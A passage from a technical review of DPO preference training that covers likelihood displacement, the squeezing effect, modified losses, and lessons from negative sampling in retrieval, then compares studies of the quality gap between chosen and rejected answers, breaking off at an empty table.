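"Router" loses less than 4 percentage points, but "neighbour" gains almost 11. The rest of that gain comes from "landlord" and "roommate", two sensible words that no one rejected. Pushing down the favourite instead raises every other word. Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple classifier that the rejected option always falls and that the most probable of the other options always rises. They add that the squeeze tends to get worse when the rejected option is less probable and when the distribution is already concentrated on a few options.

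DPO also pushes up the chosen answer, which cancels the squeeze at the first token where the two answers differ. Both pushes act on the same logits there, and the terms proportional to each token's probability subtract to zero. Only the two separate pushes from the "No" and "Never" example remain, so squeezing cannot explain displacement between one-token answers. After that token, the two answers have different preceding words, so training pushes down the rejected answer's tokens in contexts where it pushes nothing up directly.

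Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on small Pythia and Qwen models and tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences. All of these fell. Paraphrases of the rejected answers fell faster than paraphrases of the chosen ones, so the model was learning a preference that extended beyond the exact wording. To find where the lost probability went, they added up the log-probability of the most probable token at every position in each chosen answer. The average total rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data, faster than the log-probability of chosen answers rises in ordinary fine-tuning.

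The most likely tokens at successive positions don't form an answer that anyone would read, so this measurement shows that the distributions get narrower but not whether the output gets worse. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the narrowing may cause the repetitive text other researchers have seen after preference training. That is plausible, but the log-probabilities alone don't establish it.

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) observed a similar process in a small network with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the data. The chosen answers became more likely at first but later declined along with the rejected ones, and the probability shifted to the two unseen answers. The decline was mild when both answers in a pair started out fairly probable.

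Their explanation is less convincing than the simulation. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers and find that the gradient for the rejected answer is larger by a factor of π(y⁺)/π(y⁻), or a hundredfold if the probabilities are 10% and 0.1%. But a network changes probabilities through logits, and DPO's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size. The large ratio mostly reflects that a small probability must change by a large factor to change much in absolute terms.

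### Too similar and too improbable

For the prompt about the neighbour's wifi, the chosen and rejected answers might both be polite refusals, one with a lecture. What they share drops out of the update, and the remaining direction may favour neither. Garbled text from a tiny model, used as the rejected answer instead, has little in common with the chosen one. But the model being trained would almost never write it, so pushing it down further mainly strengthens whatever the model already favours. An edited copy of the chosen answer, say with two tokens swapped, can cause both problems, since it is nearly identical as a whole and very improbable at the swapped tokens. Reinforcement learning that reuses failed attempts from an older model can also end up pushing down answers that the current model would almost never write.

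Fixing one problem may cause the other, because choosing rejected answers very unlike the chosen one reduces similarity but also tends to select texts the model would never produce. By both accounts, the safest rejected answer is one that the model might well write and that lies on the other side of the intended boundary, such as its own occasional explanation of how to crack the password. Razin and colleagues' filter probably selected pairs much like this, because the model had written all the answers and selecting for low scores favoured pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal.

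*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which applies the analysis to models that read images as well as text, also links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers the model already ranks well below the chosen one. The weight σ(−m) in the DPO gradient shrinks for such pairs, but according to the paper, often not enough to stop them from doing harm. This is plausible because the weight falls slowly at β = 0.1.

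### Changing the loss instead of the data

The most direct way to protect the chosen answer is to add a fine-tuning term, −α log π(y⁺|x), to the DPO loss. This strengthens the upward push on the chosen answer and leaves the downward push on the rejected answer unchanged. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the push on the rejected answer starts with a weight of 0.05 and the push on the chosen answer with 1.05, so the model mostly learns to imitate the chosen answers. The imbalance then grows, because the DPO part fades as the margin widens while α stays constant. *Rethinking DPO* reports a deliberately extreme run, with 100 passes over a small dataset, in which this loss drove the probability of the chosen answers towards 100% and moved the model far from the reference model. In the refusal experiment, the extra term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusals more.

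*Rethinking DPO* proposes to limit how much the loss can gain from the rejected answer. Its method, Bounded-DPO, replaces π(y⁻|x) in the loss with a mixture:

λ π(y⁻|x) + (1 − λ) π₀(y⁻|x)

With λ = 0.5, the mixture can never fall below half the reference probability. Pushing the rejected answer's probability to zero therefore adds at most β log 2 to the margin, and any further improvement has to come from the chosen answer. The bound also limits how far the chosen answer's probability can fall. The margin starts at zero, so if the loss on a pair only falls, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the mixture can't drop below its starting value. Since the mixture can at worst halve, so can the chosen answer's probability. The proof covers only a single pair, and when thousands of pairs share one network, the loss on any one of them may rise.

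With a 0.5B Qwen model, the method scored 27.15 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 25.25 for DPO. With a 7B Qwen model, it scored 74.28, compared with 72.73 for DPO. Each configuration had one training run, so the gaps could be partly luck. The bound is also relative to the reference model, so a rejected answer that was already improbable before training still gets half of DPO's push at the start, when squeezing could already begin.

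Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, use the rejected answer's actual probability instead. They compute s, the geometric mean of its token probabilities under the current model, and multiply its log-ratio in the loss by a gate:

g = σ( 50 (s − 0.10) )

At s = 0.20 the gate is 0.99 and the loss is nearly ordinary DPO. The gate falls to 0.5 at s = 0.10 and to 0.08 at s = 0.05. A second version of the gate uses the least probable tenth of the tokens. Gating also helps by slowing the growth of the margin, so the pair keeps its weight and training keeps pushing up the chosen answer.

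They compared several methods on Pythia-410M, a small model, using the HH-RLHF data. The numbers are changes in log-probability since fine-tuning.

| Method | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO, which aims for a fixed margin | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO, which ties implicit rewards to fixed targets | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
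| Gated DPO (geometric mean) | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

DPO has by far the largest margin and the worst side effects, so a team that monitors only the margin would pick the wrong run. Cal-DPO does almost as well without a gate, so the table is weaker evidence for the gate than it first appears. The size of the problem also varies greatly between models. With plain DPO on the same data, the chosen answers lost 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. There is little evidence about the resulting text. Judge models preferred the gated versions 52% to 69% of the time, but on only 30 prompts, so the lower figures could easily be chance.

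Ren and Sutherland suggested a remedy that doesn't change the loss. They fine-tuned the model on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO started. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT as judge preferred the resulting model to one trained the usual way 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. Mouiche and Bahi tried the same remedy and found that the chosen answers still fell by 12.20, no better than with plain DPO. Unrelated answers did fall less, by 20.27 instead of 27.55. The two results are compatible if the extra fine-tuning reduces the fall in other answers without helping the chosen one.

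All of these methods treat the rejected answer as a unit, although much of it may be right. A failed maths solution can contain nine good steps and one bad multiplication, and DPO pushes down all ten. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) gives each rejected token its own weight. It compares the gradient that would make the token more probable with the gradient that would make the chosen answer more probable, and with the average of such gradients over the whole dataset. If the token's gradient points the same way as either, the token gets a low weight, because pushing it down would undo something worth keeping.

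When a 7B Olmo 3 model was trained on about 209,000 of the Olmo project's own preference pairs, the weighted method averaged 41.99 over 11 benchmarks, against 41.02 for DPO. Most of that gain came from two benchmarks, one of reasoning and one of coding. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the weighted method did worse than the model before any preference training. The results for different values of β are more impressive. DPO did best near β = 0.02 and lost almost all its ability at 0.002, where the weighted method reached its highest average, 47.82. The weights always lie between about 0.27 and 0.73, so the method also weakens the total push on rejected answers. But random or uniform weights with the same average did worse, so it matters which tokens the method pushes down less. The benchmarks test ability, so they don't show whether the method would have preserved refusals.

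### Why not drop the negative push altogether?

Rejected answers can be worth keeping in training despite the problems they cause. The Olmo 3 developers found that training on a strong model's reasoning alone did not help their model, but pairing it with poorer answers did. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), includes the work on squeezing. It attributes the squeezing effect to "improperly applied gradient ascent" and not to negative updates as such.

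Yan and colleagues tested how far the push on rejected answers can be weakened when a model is trained to write poems in a prescribed form. They gave the chosen and rejected answers separate values of β, fixed the chosen answer's at 0.1 and lowered the rejected answer's step by step. Lowering it a little can help, but below about 0.08 the scores no longer improved consistently. They think training then drifts back towards plain imitation and the model generalises less well. The finding comes from one task, and they say it needs more work.

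Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, object to the squeezing account more directly. Ren and Sutherland's theorem describes a single downward step, but DPO alternates thousands of such steps with upward ones as the model changes. To see what the downward part contributes over a whole run, Wang and colleagues train a model to the end and collect its answers to held-out prompts. They then return to earlier checkpoints, split the DPO gradient at each one into its chosen and rejected halves, and calculate whether a small step along each half would make those final answers more or less probable.

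On prompts like those in training, the chosen half moved the model towards its final answers, and the rejected half had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset, the chosen half also did this early in training, while the rejected half held the model back, much like a regulariser. Later, the rejected half moved the model towards its final answers and the chosen half held it back. The rejected half made this late contribution in both a Pythia model and a Qwen model. If this holds more widely, rejected answers matter most for prompts unlike those in the training data, which is also where an unintended boundary would do the most damage.

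The final answers in this test are where the model ended up, whether good or bad. If a model had drifted from refusing to complying, the method would still credit whichever half of the gradient had led there. Wang and colleagues then found better evidence that the push is useful. When they varied the relative strength of the two halves over the course of training, the resulting models beat the standard versions at preference alignment, reasoning and tool use.

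## What did image and text retrieval learn about choosing negative examples?

A retrieval system searches a large collection for the right item, such as another photo of the same face or a web page that answers a question. Developers train it with negative examples, wrong items it should score below the right one. They were comparing ways to choose negatives years before DPO existed. Their losses have nearly the same form as DPO's, so their results suggest how the choice of rejected answers may affect DPO.

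### Embeddings, triplets and the contrastive loss

Most retrieval systems turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes and that places the item at a point in space. Training moves the points so that items that belong together end up close together. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, described a face recognition system that turns each photo into 128 numbers, scaled so that every point lies on a sphere of radius 1. They trained it on triplets, each with an anchor photo, a positive (the same person) and a negative (somebody else). The triplet loss is

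max( 0, D(a,p)² − D(a,n)² + α )

where D is the distance between two embeddings and α is a margin, which they set to 0.2. Suppose the squared distance between anchor and positive is 0.5.

| Negative | Squared distance from anchor | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.4 | max(0, −0.7) = 0 |
| Semi-hard | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.4 |

In the first row, moving any of the three points slightly leaves the loss at zero, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from the triplet.

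The contrastive loss, or InfoNCE, compares the positive with many negatives at once. With s(x,y) for the similarity between a query x and an item y, it is

−log[ exp s(x,y⁺) / ( exp s(x,y⁺) + Σ exp s(x,yᵢ) ) ]

where the sum runs over the negatives. With a single negative this becomes −log σ( s(x,y⁺) − s(x,y⁻) ), which is the DPO loss with similarities in place of implicit rewards. An easy negative now has a small effect instead of none. Suppose the query is "How do I reset my router password?" and the right page scores 5. A page about email passwords scores 4, a page about buying routers 1, and a soup recipe 0. The loss pushes each negative down in proportion to the exponential of its score, so the email page gets 94% of the total push and the recipe less than 2%.

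### Hard negatives, but not the hardest

Easy negatives teach little, but Schroff and colleagues found two problems with using the hardest ones. Training could collapse early on, with the network giving every photo the same embedding, and the hardest negatives in a large dataset tend to be mislabelled or badly taken photos. They settled on semi-hard negatives, which are further from the anchor than the positive is but still within the margin, and looked for them in batches of about 1,800 photos.

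Wu, Manmatha and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning*, explained why random negatives work badly. On a sphere with 128 dimensions, almost all pairs of random points have a squared distance of about 2. With a margin of 0.2, such a negative produces a loss only if the positive's squared distance exceeds about 1.8, which means the model places two photos of the same person almost as far apart as two random photos. They proposed distance-weighted sampling, which picks negatives so that all distances come up about equally often, with a cap on how strongly it favours rare distances.

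They tested several combinations of loss function and sampling method on photos from online shops. The table gives the percentage of test photos whose nearest neighbour showed the same product.

| Loss | Random | Semi-hard | Distance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, with fixed threshold | 30.1 | 49.4 | 39.2 |
| Triplet, squared distance | – | 49.7 | 53.4 |
| Triplet, plain distance | – | 47.4 | 54.5 |
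| Pairwise, with learned threshold | 37.5 | 61.0 | 61.7 |

With semi-hard negatives, the fixed-threshold loss does as well as the squared triplet loss, so much of the triplet loss's reputation came from the sampling used with it. Replacing random negatives with semi-hard ones adds 19 to 24 points. Switching from semi-hard negatives to distance weighting adds another 4 to 7 points for the triplet losses but only 0.7 for the best loss, and it lowers the score of the fixed-threshold loss, for which Wu and colleagues couldn't find good settings. Avoiding useless negatives clearly matters, but the evidence for any particular method is weaker.

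They attributed the collapse to how the loss treats the closest negatives. When it uses squared distances, the push on a negative is proportional to its distance from the anchor. The closest negatives therefore get the weakest push, and noise in the embeddings can easily overwhelm its direction.

Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, added a second cause, which they call entanglement. All embeddings come from the same network weights, so moving the anchor towards the positive also moves whatever lies near the anchor, including a hard negative. They measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings. Write P for the anchor's similarity to the positive and N for its similarity to the negative. If the positive and the negative lie in unrelated directions from the anchor, their equations give approximately these changes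 for a small step of size b:

- P changes by +2b(1 − P²)
- N changes by −2b(1 − N²)

For example, a hard triplet might have a similarity of 0.5 between the anchor and the positive, and 0.99 between the anchor and the negative. A training step raises the positive's similarity by 1.5b and lowers the negative's by only 0.04b. Entanglement then adds a fraction of each change to the other. In their model, this fraction is the product of the two similarities, here 0.495, times a strength between 0 and 1. Even at a strength of 0.1, entanglement raises the negative's similarity by 0.07b, which exceeds the 0.04b drop, so the negative ends up closer to the anchor than before. Repeating such steps pulls all three points together.

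The model is crude, but when Xuan and colleagues tracked real triplets through the first steps of training, the hard ones moved as it predicts. This resembles the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found in DPO. In both cases the two examples share most of their representation, and a training step that should separate them moves them in the same direction. In retrieval, the negative becomes more similar to the anchor along with the positive, while in DPO the chosen answer becomes less probable along with the rejected one.

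Their remedy is to push the negative away without pulling the positive closer whenever the negative is nearer to the anchor than the positive is. On a dataset of hotel rooms, where photos of one hotel vary a lot and different hotels look alike, the share of correct first results rose from 18.78% with semi-hard negatives to 29.24%. It rose only from 56.7% to 57.7% on birds and from 81.0% to 81.9% on shop products. The gain was largest on the hotel photos, which had by far the most hard triplets left late in training and so the most errors that semi-hard selection ignored.

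### Taking negatives from the current model

A text retriever must find the right passage among millions, and the wrong passages that are hardest to tell from the right one change as it trains. *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (Xiong, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the model itself to select negatives. Its method, ANCE, regularly recomputes the embeddings of the whole collection with a recent copy of the model, searches the collection for each training question, and samples negatives at random from the top 200 results, excluding passages marked as correct.

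They compared it with other sources of negatives on MS MARCO, a set of real search questions with 8.8 million passages. BM25 in the table is a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The score for a question is 1 if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to 1/10 for tenth place, and 0 if it ranks lower.

| Source of negatives | Average score |
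|---|---|
| Random | 0.261 |
| Hardest in the same training batch | 0.256 |
| BM25 | 0.299 |
| BM25 and random, mixed | 0.311 |
| ANCE | 0.330 |

Picking the hardest passage in a batch was no better than picking at random, because the hardest of a few random passages is still easy. Xiong and colleagues checked how many training negatives were among the 100 passages that the trained model ranked highest. The overlap was zero for both random and hardest batch negatives and 15% for BM25 negatives. For ANCE negatives, it started at 63% and approached 100%.

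Keeping the negatives up to date takes a lot of computation. Recomputing all the embeddings took about ten hours, so the model always trained on negatives from a slightly older copy of itself. If the copy was too old, or the learning rate too high, training became erratic. Refreshing the negatives twice as often made training smooth but needed twice as many processors for the recomputation. DPO on a fixed dataset has a similar problem, because the answers become more off-policy as the model changes.

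### What easy negatives let a model get away with

*Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation* (Zhang and Stratos, 2021) gives an example in which the kind of negative changed what a model learned. The task was entity linking, which means matching a phrase in a text to the encyclopaedia entry it refers to. One test passage, from a fan encyclopaedia for a video game, mentioned the "destruction" of a city called Mournhold. A model trained on random negatives suggested entries for characters and places named in the passage. A model trained on hard negatives suggested battles and disasters, including the correct entry, "Sack of Mournhold".

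Zhang and Stratos think that a model can reject random negatives just by matching names, but not hard negatives, which also share names with the passage. If so, the random negatives taught a difference that fitted the training data but wasn't the intended one. This is still a hypothesis, but it is supported by the fact that the mentions that improved most had little word overlap with the right entry. For a standard architecture, the share of test mentions with the right entry among the top 64 results rose from 81.80% to 84.87%.

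### How sampling biases the gradient

Zhang and Stratos also worked out how the choice of negatives distorts training. Ideally, the loss would compare the right answer with every wrong one, and training would lower the score of each wrong answer y in proportion to p(y), the probability the model gives it. With only a few sampled negatives, training instead lowers the score in proportion to γ(y), which is the chance that y is sampled times its share of the probability within the sample. The bias for each answer is p(y) − γ(y).

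Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to the right answer, 30% to a plausible wrong answer, and 5% to each of two clearly wrong answers, and each training step uses one negative. The table compares how strongly a step raises or lowers each score on average.

| Answer | All negatives | One random negative | One negative drawn from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.40 | +0.16 | +0.27 |
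| Rival | −0.30 | −0.11 | −0.25 |
| Each hopeless answer | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

Drawing negatives from the model makes training lower the rival wrong answer's score by close to the right amount. The advantage over random negatives is far greater with millions of wrong answers, because a random draw would almost never include the rival.

Zhang and Stratos go on to state that the bias disappears completely once the model matches the true distribution, if the negatives are independent draws from the model. This second theorem is wrong as stated, because the proof doesn't count how often an answer appears in the sample. Suppose two answers are right 80% and 20% of the time, and the model has learned exactly these frequencies. With one negative from the model, γ for the first answer is

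0.8 × 0.8 + 2 × (0.8 × 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.896

The first term covers cases where the answer is both the positive and the negative, and the second covers cases where it is only one of them. Since 0.896 is more than 0.8, training lowers the answer's probability even though it was already correct. The probability settles at 67%, which is odds of 2:1 instead of the true 4:1. The ratio formula for DPO gives the same result, because dividing the 4:1 odds among the positives by the 2:1 odds among the negatives gives 2:1. Training with uniformly random negatives would eventually lead to the correct 80%.

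The error hardly matters for entity linking, where a mention normally has one right entry. In a simulation with 1,000 possible labels and a sharply peaked true distribution, Zhang and Stratos measured a bias that vanished with hard negatives and persisted with random ones. The error doesn't matter much for search either, since the better answer still comes first. But a language model samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, and many prompts have several good answers, so the same error would change how often users see each one.

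### Negatives that are really positives

A passage that scores almost as high as the correct one may also be correct. In the MS MARCO dataset, annotators marked an average of 1.1 passages per question as correct, and training treats the rest of the 8.8 million as wrong. Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, read top-ranked passages that were unmarked and found that 70% of them answered the question. Most hard negatives drawn from such passages would therefore train the retriever to reject correct answers.

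They filtered the negatives with a cross-encoder, a slower model that reads the question and the passage together, and kept only passages that it classified as wrong with high confidence. But the cross-encoder was trained on the same incomplete labels, with negatives from the same top-ranked passages, so its training data contained many of the errors it was supposed to catch. Requiring high confidence probably helps, because contradictory labels tend to lower a model's confidence.

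Not every paper found filtering necessary. *Condenser* (2021), which introduced a way to pretrain retrievers, reports clear gains from unfiltered hard negatives, whereas RocketQA's performance dropped a lot without the filter. *Condenser* suggests that its better retriever found better negatives, and estimates that filtering takes thousands of times as much computation as finding the negatives. ANCE also improved without a filter, perhaps because it drew negatives from the top 200 passages, and false negatives are probably much rarer at rank 150 than at rank 5.

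Safeguards based on the score of the known right answer, or positive, take less work. A developer could, for example, drop every candidate that scores above 95% of the positive's score. If the positive scores 0.80, the cutoff is 0.76. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, describes a related method called SimANS, which samples negatives ranked near the positive that are neither too hard nor too easy. Such rules are only as reliable as the scores. They also remove the wrong answers that the model scores highest, which are the mistakes that most need correcting.

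Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, left the false negatives in and corrected the loss for them. If a fraction τ of random examples belong to the same class as the anchor, then the average over all examples is a mixture of two averages, one over the same class and one over the others. Solving for the second gives

average over true negatives = ( average over all − τ × average over same class ) / ( 1 − τ )

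The averages are of exp s, which the contrastive loss sums. With ten equally common classes, τ is 0.1. If exp s averages 2.0 over random examples and 6.0 over examples of the same class, the corrected value is (2.0 − 0.6)/0.9, or about 1.56. The method doesn't require identifying the false negatives, because it uses altered copies of the anchor image as the examples of its class. The correction raised accuracy on STL10, an image benchmark, by 4.26 points and improved results on four of six language tasks. It needs a value for τ, however, and *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) points out that it assumes τ is the same for every example.

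*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) combined this correction with hard negatives by weighting each negative by exp(b·s), where s is the negative's score and b sets how strongly to favour hard ones. With b = 0 all negatives count equally, and with b = 1 a negative that scores 2 points higher counts 7.4 times as much. On STL10, accuracy was 7.3 points higher than with the standard loss and 3.2 points higher than the best result with the correction alone. Training needed 60 passes over the data to match the standard loss's result after 400. On CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, the advantage disappeared when there were many negatives.

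Raising b too far made the results worse. But when Robinson and colleagues repeated the test using the true class labels to supply the same-class examples for the correction, accuracy kept rising with b until it levelled off. So in their experiments, the damage from very hard negatives came from imperfect correction for false negatives, not from the hardness itself. Xuan and colleagues had true labels and still saw collapse, but each of their triplets used only the single hardest negative, while Robinson and colleagues spread the weight over hundreds. Very hard negatives can therefore fail for a second reason, which better labels don't fix.

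### What should carry over to preference training

The finding about shortcuts should carry over to preference training, because it depends only on whether a simple rule is enough to fit the data. If every rejected answer to the wifi prompt is garbled text from a tiny model, a model can get every comparison right by favoring fluent sentences, just as matching names was enough against random entries. False negatives are likely to be at least as common as in search, since an open-ended prompt has many good answers and a rejected answer that scores close to the chosen one may be another of them. Entanglement should carry over too, and likelihood displacement suggests that it does.

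In retrieval, easy negatives mostly waste computing time, because they produce no gradient under the triplet loss and almost none under the contrastive loss. But in DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, however bad the rejected answer is, so even a garbled answer has a substantial effect on the model at first and can set off the squeezing effect.

The larger difference is that a language model's probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability a rejected answer loses may go to answers that nobody has written or checked. A search engine can only return items from its collection, and their scores don't have to add up to anything. Lowering the score of the email page doesn't automatically raise the soup recipe's, and even if shared weights did raise it, the recipe would be an existing page that testers could find. This difference also makes Xuan and colleagues' remedy look risky for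 DPO. If training dropped the pull on the positive and kept only the push on the negative, nothing would direct the lost probability towards the chosen answer.

Retrieval training also has a safeguard that preference pairs often lack. Negatives often come from the same batch, so the right passage for one question serves as a wrong passage for all the others. Long or well-written passages then make up the same share of the positives as of the negatives, so the network can't identify the positives by style alone and has to compare the passage with the question. In preference training, when a large model writes every chosen answer and a small one writes every rejected answer, the trained model can tell them apart without using the prompt.

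### When more negatives make things worse

Recommendation is partly like search and partly like conversation. A language model reads what a user has listened to or bought and picks the next item from a list of candidates, and every item the user skipped can serve as a rejected answer. *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of increasing the number of rejected items. It used three variants of DPO on LastFM, a music dataset, and measured how often the model picked the right item out of 21.

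| Method | 1 rejected item | Best result | 19 rejected items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO | 62.2% | 63.3% (with 3) | 59.4% |
| MPPO | – | 69.2% (with 5) | 66.5% |
| S-DPO | 63.9% | 67.5% (with 19) | 67.5% |

DMPO's training loss kept falling while its recommendations got worse. The share of rejected items that the model rated at least as likely as the correct item rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to easy negatives, which far outnumber the hard ones and dominate the gradient.

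DMPO's loss compares the chosen item's implicit reward with the average over all the rejected items. Suppose 14 rejected items are 6 points below the chosen one and the fifteenth is 1 point above it. The average margin is 5.5, so the loss is close to zero, and its gradient with respect to the fifteenth item's reward has a magnitude of only 0.0003. S-DPO puts the implicit rewards into a softmax, as the contrastive loss does with similarities, and the same gradient has a magnitude of 0.72. This difference would explain why S-DPO kept improving as the number of negatives grew.

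Hu and colleagues' method, DynamicPO, keeps only the rejected items that the model rates above the right one. If there are none, it sorts the rejected items into three groups by likelihood and keeps the most likely group. It also adjusts β for each item. With 15 rejected items, DynamicPO raised DMPO's accuracy from 58.5% to 66.6%. Keeping just the three most likely items gave 64.9%, so most of the benefit comes from discarding easy items. With 19 rejected items, S-DPO gained only about one point from DynamicPO, as one would expect if the softmax already does most of this selection.

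LastFM has 1,220 listening histories, with about a tenth of them used for testing, so differences of a point or two mean little. The improvement over DMPO was also large on books (53.5% to 67.3%) and video games (63.8% to 69.9%). But users don't necessarily dislike the songs they skip, and the skipped songs that a model rates highest are probably the ones they are most likely to enjoy. The test counts only the next song played as correct, so it can't show whether training against skipped songs made the recommendations worse.

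## How much worse than the chosen answer should the rejected one be?

In retrieval, the most useful negatives were hard but seldom the hardest. Before applying this finding to preference pairs, a developer has to decide what "hard" means, because work on DPO uses the word in three senses.

### Three meanings of "hard"

A rejected answer can be close to the chosen one in judged quality, with only a small quality gap (the difference between their scores from a judge or reward model). It can be close in wording, so that a few edits turn one answer into the other. It can also be an answer to which the model in training currently assigns a high probability or implicit reward.

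In the earlier example about the neighbour's wifi, a refusal with a lecture is close to the chosen answer in quality. The edited copy that suggests guessing the neighbour's password is close in wording, but a careful judge would score it far lower, and the model would rarely write it. A fluent guide to cracking the password is far from the chosen answer in both quality and wording, but a model that complies too readily may produce it often.

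Pan and colleagues, Geng and colleagues, and Xiao, Ye and colleagues (*Finding the Sweet Spot*, 2025) varied the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues varied how highly the current model scores the rejected answer, and also tested near copies of the chosen one. Lu, Zhu and Yu (*Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, 2026) looked for wrong maths solutions that are hard in all three senses.

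### Changing one answer at a time

Pan and colleagues gathered answers to 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A reward model scored the answers, and the researchers kept five per prompt, ranging from best to worst. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, on different combinations of these answers. Their main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares the trained model's answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed baseline model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. The last column averages the scores on their four other benchmarks, which cover knowledge, maths, following instructions and truthfulness.

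| Chosen | Rejected | Quality gap | AlpacaEval win rate | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no preference training) | | | 12.7% | 65.0 |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6% | 69.1 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2% | 69.9 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5% | 69.9 |
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5% | 71.2 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9% | 70.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7% | 68.6 |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8% | 68.3 |

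Pan and colleagues found that when the best answer was always the chosen one, the win rate ranged only from 33.6% to 36.5%, depending on which answer was rejected. When the worst answer was always the rejected one, better chosen answers raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. They conclude that the quality of the chosen answers matters more than the quality of the rejected ones.

The second comparison also widens the gap, from 3.6 to 7.6, so it can't separate the two effects on its own. But "best over low" and "low over worst" have similar gaps, and their win rates differ by almost 9 points. Pan and colleagues also ran controls that kept the chosen answers identical and swapped in worse rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points to the win rate, and widening from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8. When they instead held the gap roughly constant and improved both answers, the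 win rate rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

Two details weaken their conclusion a little. They report no consistent trend as the rejected answer gets worse. That is true on a smaller dataset of 4,603 prompts, but on UltraFeedback the win rate and the scores for knowledge and following instructions all rise slightly at every step. The chosen answer's greater influence also depends heavily on AlpacaEval. On the other four benchmarks, improving the chosen answers from low to best adds 2.9 points, while worsening the rejected ones from high to worst adds a little over 2.

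### Weak answers over weaker ones

Geng and colleagues started from the same model but emphasized nearly the opposite. The Tülu developers had built that model's preference data from strong models' answers, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the judging alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues used no judge. For about 265,000 prompts, they used Qwen 2.5 3B to write the chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write the rejected one.

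Training on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. The 3B model averages 57.5, about the same as the trained model did before this training. On AlpacaEval, the trained model reached 36.1%, about double the 3B model's 17.8%. These results are hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' remark that one can't reasonably expect a model to end up much better than its chosen answers.

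To find out what drove the gains, Geng and colleagues repeated the procedure with all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5B to 72B parameters, always choosing the larger model's answer. GPT-4o scored a sample of answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. Results improved as the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Better chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the trained model's own, and hardly at all after that. When the chosen answers came from the 1.5B model, training helped less than expected from the score gap, probably because those answers were much worse than what the trained model could already write.

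Two datasets made the model worse than no preference training. One preferred a 72B model's answers to a 32B model's, and the other preferred the 72B model's answers to a 14B model's. In both cases, the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that training does harm when both answers are much better than the model's own, because it then makes good behaviour less likely. Likelihood displacement could also explain the harm, since two competent answers to one prompt have much in common, but Geng and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

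### How far the two results agree

Some of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Pan and colleagues base their conclusion on AlpacaEval, where the chosen answer matters most, while Geng and colleagues average over 11 benchmarks, most of which have right and wrong answers.

The ranges of chosen quality may also differ. If chosen quality matters only up to the trained model's own level, Pan and colleagues would see a large effect wherever their lower tiers fall below that level. It is plausible that some do, since many of UltraFeedback's answers come from older models, but Pan and colleagues don't report how their reward model scores the trained model's own answers. There is also no way to convert a gap of 0.55 on GPT-4o's scale into points from that reward model.

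Neither the quality of the chosen answer nor the gap between the two answers is all that matters, though. Training on 72B answers over 14B answers did damage, but that dataset should have been among the best if only chosen quality mattered. "Low over worst" also didn't match "best over low", although it should have if only the gap mattered.

### Twenty-one pairings from one model's answers

Both effects appear in an experiment by Xiao and colleagues. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they drew 200 answers from the model they were about to train and scored them with a reward model. They then picked seven: the lowest, the highest, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations (SD) on either side of it. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings. The table gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 23.8% before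 training.

| Rejected | Chosen: −2 SD | −1 SD | Mean | +1 SD | +2 SD | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
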